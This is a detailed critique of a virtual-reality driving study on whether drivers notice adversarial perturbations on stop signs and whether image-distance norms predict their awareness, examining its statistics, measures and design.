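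In the second pilot, many people struggled to see the pattern on the adversarial sign because the light was dim and distant objects looked blurred. They often started braking when they saw a red object shaped like a stop sign far ahead, then paid it little attention as they got closer. In response, Ma and colleagues brightened the scene, changed the weather and cut the speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour. Because these changes were meant to make the signs easier to see, the share of drivers who noticed an alteration is a poor guide to how many would notice it on a real road.

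The main study had 89 participants, all with US driving licences. None wore glasses, which can interfere with the eye tracker. Sixty-two were men, 83 were 35 or younger, and 64 had no experience with automated vehicles. The advertisement said the study was about how easy it was to operate an automated vehicle in virtual reality, so that participants would not arrive looking for altered signs.

After about ten minutes of practice, each person completed the drive and answered questions about it. They then learned about adversarial attacks, drove again with a different adversarial sign, and tried a video version modelled on earlier work such as Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023).

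### Eight signs and three measures

Ma and colleagues used eight adversarial signs:

- one each from RP2, SLAP and FTE
- three from ShadowAttack, with a shadow coefficient of 0.10, 0.45 or 0.70, where a higher number means a weaker perturbation
- two with FGSM noise, at an ε of 0.0175 or 0.02, which is about 4.5 or 5.1 levels on the 0–255 scale.

Only the FGSM signs fit the usual L_∞ budget of 8 levels. The study did not include L_∞ among its distances, so it tests the general idea that a norm predicts what people notice, but not the most common version, the L_∞ budget.

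The researchers used three measures of awareness. Two concern perceptual awareness and the third concerns responsive awareness.

**Mean fixation duration** is the average time a driver's gaze stays on one point. The headset records gaze 90 times a second. The program extends a line from the eye in the direction of gaze and calculates where the line crosses the plane of the sign. If that point lies within the sign's four corners, the driver is looking at the sign. Gaze counts as a fixation while its speed stays below a set limit.

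The published procedure also counts any fast eye movement shorter than 75 milliseconds as part of a fixation. Eye movements between nearby points are often shorter than that, so one long recorded fixation may be several glances at different parts of the sign.

In a survey after the drive, participants rated how abnormal each sign looked compared with a standard stop sign, from 1 ("normal as usual") to 5 ("very abnormal"). They could watch a recording of their drive while they answered, so a high rating may reflect what they saw on the replay. They also knew by then that the car had driven through the third intersection, which could have made the sign there seem stranger.

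**Takeover** records whether the driver took control before reaching the adversarial sign.

Ma and colleagues also measured the distance the gaze travels between fixations, but kept fixation duration because it agreed better with the ratings (Pearson correlation of 0.56). They treated some disagreements between measures as outliers and removed them. Both choices make the measures look more consistent than they would in the full data. Removing outliers may also have excluded drivers who stared at a sign but still thought it was normal, a group that matters in a study of noticing.

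### From the dirty sign to the adversarial one

All three measures rose between the second intersection and the third.

| Measure | Dirty sign | Adversarial signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fixation duration | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Abnormality rating | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Takeover | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The average rating rose from a little above "slightly abnormal" to between "moderately" and "mostly abnormal". The fixation figures would be plausible in seconds, but Ma and colleagues say they rescaled all three measures to run between a minimum and a maximum. The ratings in the table are still on the five-point scale, so they can't have been rescaled this way, and it is unclear which of the other figures were. Ma and colleagues call the increases significant without giving a test result.

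The experiment leaves open whether drivers can tell an attack from ordinary dirt. The third intersection differed from the second in three ways: it had a different sign, it came later, and the car did not stop. Any of these could have raised the figures. The experiment also used only one dirty sign, and a muddier one might have scored as high as the adversarial signs.

The car's failure to stop is the most obvious alternative explanation for the takeovers, but the timing limits how many it could explain. At the programmed deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the car needs

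13.4² / (2 × 10) ≈ 9 metres

to stop. If it held its speed until it had to brake that hard, its approach to all three signs was identical until the last 9 metres. It covers that distance in 0.67 seconds. A driver who waited for the car to brake as it had before would therefore have had very little time to notice that it hadn't, find the button and press it before reaching the sign.

Many drivers presumably expected the car to slow down earlier, as a person would. The car had also braked late at the first two signs, stopping abruptly at both. After that, some people may have decided to brake for themselves at the third intersection, whatever was on the sign. One participant took over at every intersection, explaining that they could never fully trust an automated car.

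Avara records the car's position throughout, so the distance at which each driver took over would help separate these explanations. Takeovers more than 9 metres away can't be responses to a missed braking point. If these early takeovers were much more common at the third sign than at the second, either the sign or its place in the sequence must have been responsible. Ma and colleagues don't publish these distances.

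The survey suggests that many drivers noticed the failure too late to prevent it, or noticed and did nothing. On the first drive, 57 people correctly reported that the car had behaved strangely at the third intersection, but only 37 had taken over, so at least 20 must have noticed the error without taking control in time. Another question asked whether people had missed each sign, noticed it and done nothing, or taken over. The paper does not report the answers, which would have distinguished people who missed a sign from those who noticed it but chose not to act.

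### Results for each attack

SLAP and FTE drew longer fixations and higher abnormality ratings than the other attacks. The attacks ranked quite differently by takeover rate. The table also gives the PSD values that Ma and colleagues list, apparently rescaled so that the largest is 1.

| Attack | Drivers who took over | PSD |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowAttack | 81 per cent | 0.21, 0.13 and 0.12 |
| FGSM | 70 per cent | 0.14 and 0.22 |
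| FTE | 58 per cent | Not listed |
| SLAP | 52 per cent | 1.0 |
| RP2 | Not listed | 0.13 |

Drivers looked longest at SLAP and FTE and found them among the strangest, but they took over less often for these signs than for faint FGSM noise. If people took over mainly because a sign looked wrong, they would probably have done so more often for SLAP and FTE. Differences between the groups of drivers may explain part of this result. With 89 drivers and eight signs, about 11 would have seen each sign on the first drive, and a rate of 70 per cent among 11 people has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

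The drivers' comments on ShadowAttack show that people can interpret the same kind of mark differently. One driver switched to manual control after seeing "a big black hole on a stop sign" and guessing that the sign was broken. Another saw a shadow from far away and slowed down for a better look. A third noticed the shadow with a coefficient of 0.70 but thought it was normal.

Two of the attacks appeared at more than one strength, which allows a simpler comparison. All three measures of awareness were higher for FGSM noise at an ε of 0.02 than at 0.0175, and so were all four image distances. This fits the assumption behind a norm budget that larger changes are easier to notice. However, the two signs differ by only 0.64 of a level per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, which hardly anyone could be expected to see. If the two signs were equally noticeable, all three measures would still be higher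 for the stronger one at least one time in eight by chance.

For ShadowAttack, fixations became shorter as the shadow coefficient rose from 0.10 to 0.70 and the perturbation weakened. The abnormality rating and the L_1 distance were both lowest at 0.45. L_1 therefore matched the ratings better than the coefficient did, but it did not follow the trend in fixations.

### Takeover rates of 42 and 69 per cent

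Ma and colleagues report that 37 of the 89 drivers (42 per cent) took over at the adversarial sign before the education session, which seems inconsistent with reading their takeover value of 0.69 as 69 per cent.

The rates for each attack fit the first figure much better than the second. Suppose that equal numbers of drivers met each of the eight signs. Even if nobody took over for RP2, the other seven signs would give an overall rate of

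(3 × 81 + 2 × 70 + 58 + 52) / 8 ≈ 62 per cent.

If the overall rate was 69 per cent, the rate for RP2 would be about 59 per cent, which is quite plausible. A rate of 42 per cent is impossible unless the groups were very unequal.

Removing outliers is unlikely to explain the gap. Raising the rate from 42 to 69 per cent would require dropping about 35 of the 52 drivers who did not take over while keeping everyone who did. The researchers say about 5 per cent of the survey answers were unreliable.

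The reported rates may combine the two drives. SLAP's rate of 52 per cent requires at least 21 drivers or drives, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 52. Twenty-one is about twice the number expected for one sign on one drive. But drivers took over on 37 first drives and 57 second drives, or 53 per cent altogether, which is still too low.

Ma and colleagues also use this measure's name in two senses. They first use it for the proportion of drivers who took over, and later for the time at which a driver stopped the car, with negative values for stops before the sign. A rescaled time could easily be 0.69 even if 69 per cent of drivers had not taken over. The 42 per cent figure is easier to interpret because it comes with a count.

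The number of participants is also inconsistent. It is 89 in the recruitment section, the demographics table and the takeover counts, but 60 in the introduction and the limitations section. The figure of 60 may be left over from an earlier stage of the study, before more people took part, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The pilot studies had 15 participants according to one passage and two groups of eight according to another. These discrepancies make it hard to know which drivers contributed to each result, though they don't show that the main findings are wrong.

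### Correlations between image distance and awareness

Ma and colleagues compared distances with reactions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match, −1 when they are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Image distance | Fixation duration | Takeover | Abnormality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| L_2 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| ASS | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.54 |
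| PSD | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.36 |

None of the four distances has large positive correlations with all three measures, as a good predictor of awareness would. L_1 correlates best with takeovers but slightly negatively with fixation, while L_2 correlates positively with fixation but negatively with takeovers.

Ma and colleagues draw several conclusions from these figures. In the abstract, they write that current measures fail to reflect what drivers perceive. In the introduction, they describe a correlation between PSD and perceptual awareness, and in the results they single out L_2 as more relevant to how people perceive attacks. How well the figures support these conclusions depends first on what the researchers counted as one observation.

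### Seven signs or 89 drivers

If each driver counts as one observation, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and seven of the twelve values do. If each of the eight signs counts as one observation, the threshold is about 0.74, and none of the values is close to it. The paper does not clearly state which unit of observation it used.

The values themselves provide a clue. When n signs have no ties, Spearman's correlation is

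ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a sign's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always an even number, so only certain values of ρ are possible. For seven signs, they are the multiples of 1/28. All eight correlations with fixation and rating are multiples of 1/28 after rounding: −0.11 is −3/28, 0.36 is 10/28, −0.54 is −15/28, and so on. Only about 28 per cent of two-decimal numbers have this property, so eight unrelated numbers would all have it about once in 26,000 times. With eight untied signs, −0.11, −0.25, −0.39 and −0.54 are all impossible.

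Two of the four correlations in the takeover column, 0.13 and −0.02, are impossible for seven signs without ties, but all four are possible if two signs tied on the takeover measure. Ties are common among percentages from small groups and rare among average times, which suggests that the column uses the proportion of drivers who took over.

The correlations therefore almost certainly compare seven signs. This matches the paper's references to "seven adversarial image settings" and its list of seven PSD values, which leaves out FTE. With seven signs, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant. The largest in the table is −0.54, and a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

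The threshold of 0.21 would have been misleading even if Ma and colleagues had treated each driver as an observation. Everyone who saw the SLAP sign has the same PSD value, so testing ten more drivers with that sign would add information about SLAP but almost none about PSD in general.

### The direction of the ratings

Taken at face value, the correlations with the abnormality rating contradict the idea behind a norm budget. If 5 means "very abnormal", the negative correlations for L_1, L_2 and PSD mean that drivers found signs with larger changes less abnormal.

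The meaning of a negative value for ASS depends on how the researchers scored ASS. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) scores it as similarity, so a higher value means a less perceptible change. With that scoring, −0.54 is in the expected direction, because drivers rated signs as more abnormal when they were less similar to the original. But Ma and colleagues describe ASS as a measure of "perceptual difference" and interpret its correlation with takeovers as a result about dissimilarity. If they reversed the score to match the other three distances, −0.54 is in the wrong direction.

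The rating scale may also have been reversed. The survey asked people to rate each sign's "normality", but the answers ran from normal to very abnormal. If the researchers treated a high number as normal when they calculated the correlations, every correlation in the column has the opposite meaning.

| | ASS measures similarity | ASS measures difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 means very abnormal | ASS has the expected direction; L_1, L_2 and PSD do not | No distance has the expected direction |
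| 5 means normal | L_1, L_2 and PSD have the expected direction; ASS does not | All four have the expected direction |

The published PSD values make the first row doubtful. SLAP has by far the highest PSD, and Ma and colleagues report that drivers rated SLAP and FTE as more abnormal than the other attacks. If the seven signs are those with listed PSD values, SLAP should rank first for both PSD and abnormality. The lowest possible correlation between the two would then be −0.25, with the other six signs in exactly opposite orders, but the paper gives −0.36.

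So either SLAP did not have the highest rating among the seven, or the calculation used a different seven, or the rating was reversed. A reversed rating would also fit the researchers' favourable view of L_2, which is hard to understand if L_2 ranks signs the wrong way round. The definition of ASS suggests that it measures similarity, but its correlations with fixation and rating have the same direction as those of L_2 and PSD, which is more typical of a difference score. With only seven signs, this is weak evidence, and the published figures cannot settle whether the rating was reversed or whether ASS measures similarity or difference.

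SLAP also accounts for the positive correlation between PSD and fixation. If SLAP ranks first on both, removing it changes the correlation from 0.29 across seven signs to −0.14 across the other six. Ma and colleagues suggest that SLAP's high PSD partly explains why drivers noticed it, but one unusual sign isn't enough evidence that PSD predicts noticing in general. People may have looked at SLAP's projected pattern because they had never seen anything like it on a road.

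### How far the correlations support the conclusion

The twelve correlations in the table look much like what unrelated rankings would produce. Their typical size (root mean square) is 0.30, compared with 0.41 expected by chance for seven signs. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that any of the four distances predicts drivers' awareness.

The experiment doesn't show that the distances fail either. The correlation of 0.36 between L_2 distance and fixation is compatible with a true value from about −0.55 to 0.88. Even if a distance had a true correlation of 0.7 with drivers' reactions, a study of seven signs would find a significant result only about a third of the time. Small groups of drivers make a significant result even less likely, because random differences between groups change the order of the signs.

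Ma and colleagues' conclusion is therefore stronger than their data allow. It may well be true, since observers in other experiments noticed different kinds of change at very different norms. But Avara provides little evidence against the view that L_2 works well for road signs.

The distances may also be inaccurate because Ma and colleagues took the FTE sign from an image in another paper. If its background colour, size or position differed slightly from those of the normal sign, a pixel distance would include those differences along with the attack's changes.

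### What the headset can show

The headset was an HTC VIVE Focus 3, which has 2,448 by 2,448 pixels for each eye and a field of view of up to 120 degrees. It shows about 20 pixels per degree, while the average visual limit that Ashraf and colleagues measured for black-and-white patterns is 94. In the headset, a 75 cm stop sign is only about 29 pixels wide from 30 metres away and fewer than 100 pixels wide from 9 metres.

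This affects the eight signs differently. A large shadow or a bright projected pattern is visible when the sign is 29 pixels across, but fine noise is not. If the FGSM noise were 300 pixels wide, the headset could not show each pixel separately until the driver was about 3 metres, or 0.2 seconds, from the sign. The classifiers behind these attacks typically take pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Noise computed at that size and stretched over the sign would have squares more than 2 cm wide, which the headset could show from about 27 metres, or two seconds, away.

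Two FGSM signs with the same ε, and so the same L_∞ norm, could therefore look quite different in the drive. The paper does not report how coarse the noise on the sign was. If the noise was fine, the 70 per cent takeover rate for FGSM can hardly have come from drivers seeing it, and the car's behaviour or the sign's position is a more likely cause.

Avara's participants saw signs in far less detail than they would through a real windscreen, which made alterations harder to notice. But the virtual road had no other cars or pedestrians, so participants could look at the sign for the whole approach, which made alterations easier to notice. These two errors may partly cancel out for some signs and not for others.

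### The effect of education

Between the two drives, participants learned how adversarial attacks work and saw examples of altered stop signs. The number who took over at the adversarial sign then rose from 37 of 89 (42 per cent) to 57 (64 per cent). Ratings of abnormality also changed (p = 0.023), and the number who correctly identified where the car had misbehaved rose from 57 to 75.

The rise in takeovers is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper does not report how many people changed in each direction, but the totals imply that at least 20 started taking over (if nobody stopped) and at most 52 did (if 32 stopped). Even with 52 starting and 32 stopping, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, gives a p-value of about 0.03.

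No control group drove twice without the lesson, so the rise can't be attributed to the education. Everyone had just been in a car that drove through a stop sign, and in the first pilot that experience alone made people more careful at the next intersection. The survey had also asked participants whether they noticed anything unusual about the signs or the car, so attentive participants would have known what the study was about.

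The education session may have revealed to participants where to expect the attack. One of its questions showed the stop signs that they "may have encountered" at the third intersection and asked which one they remembered. The second drive had the same three intersections, so a participant could have taken over at the third without looking at the sign. The question also conflicts with the researchers' statement that the images used for education were independent of those in the experiment.

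After the lesson and the first drive, 32 of the 89 drivers still did not take over, even though they knew about the attacks, had seen examples and had good reason to expect one at the third intersection. Ma and colleagues attribute most of these cases to especially deceptive signs, such as the ShadowAttack sign with a coefficient of 0.70. These failures to take over are more informative than the increase in takeovers, because nearly every flaw in the design should have made takeovers more likely.

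### Follow-up work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the Avara driving experiment. The closest later study is the preliminary driving-simulator poster by Li and colleagues. Garcia and colleagues tested more signs and more people, but they used still pictures.

Ma and colleagues released Avara's code, and the equipment is cheap enough for other groups to repeat the experiment. A table of each sign's four distances and three average responses would settle which direction the ratings run and how ASS was scored. A new experiment would need many more signs, about 30, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Each driver could see several of them in random order.

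The car's behaviour should also vary independently of the signs, so that it sometimes stops correctly at an altered sign and sometimes drives through a normal one. If drivers took over equally often at normal and altered signs when the car failed to slow down, no image distance could predict those takeovers. If they took over more often at altered signs while the car was still behaving normally, they would be reacting to the alteration, and researchers could test which distance best predicts their takeovers.
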